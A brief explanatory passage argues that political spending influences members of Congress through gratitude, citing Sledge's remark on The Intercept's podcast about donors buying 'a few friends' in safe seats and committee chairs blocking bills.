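Political spending may influence members of Congress more through gratitude than through fear. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that donors may spend on safe seats to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. A committee chair in a safe seat can block a bill by leaving it off the calendar, and a count of elections won or lost would not include that.
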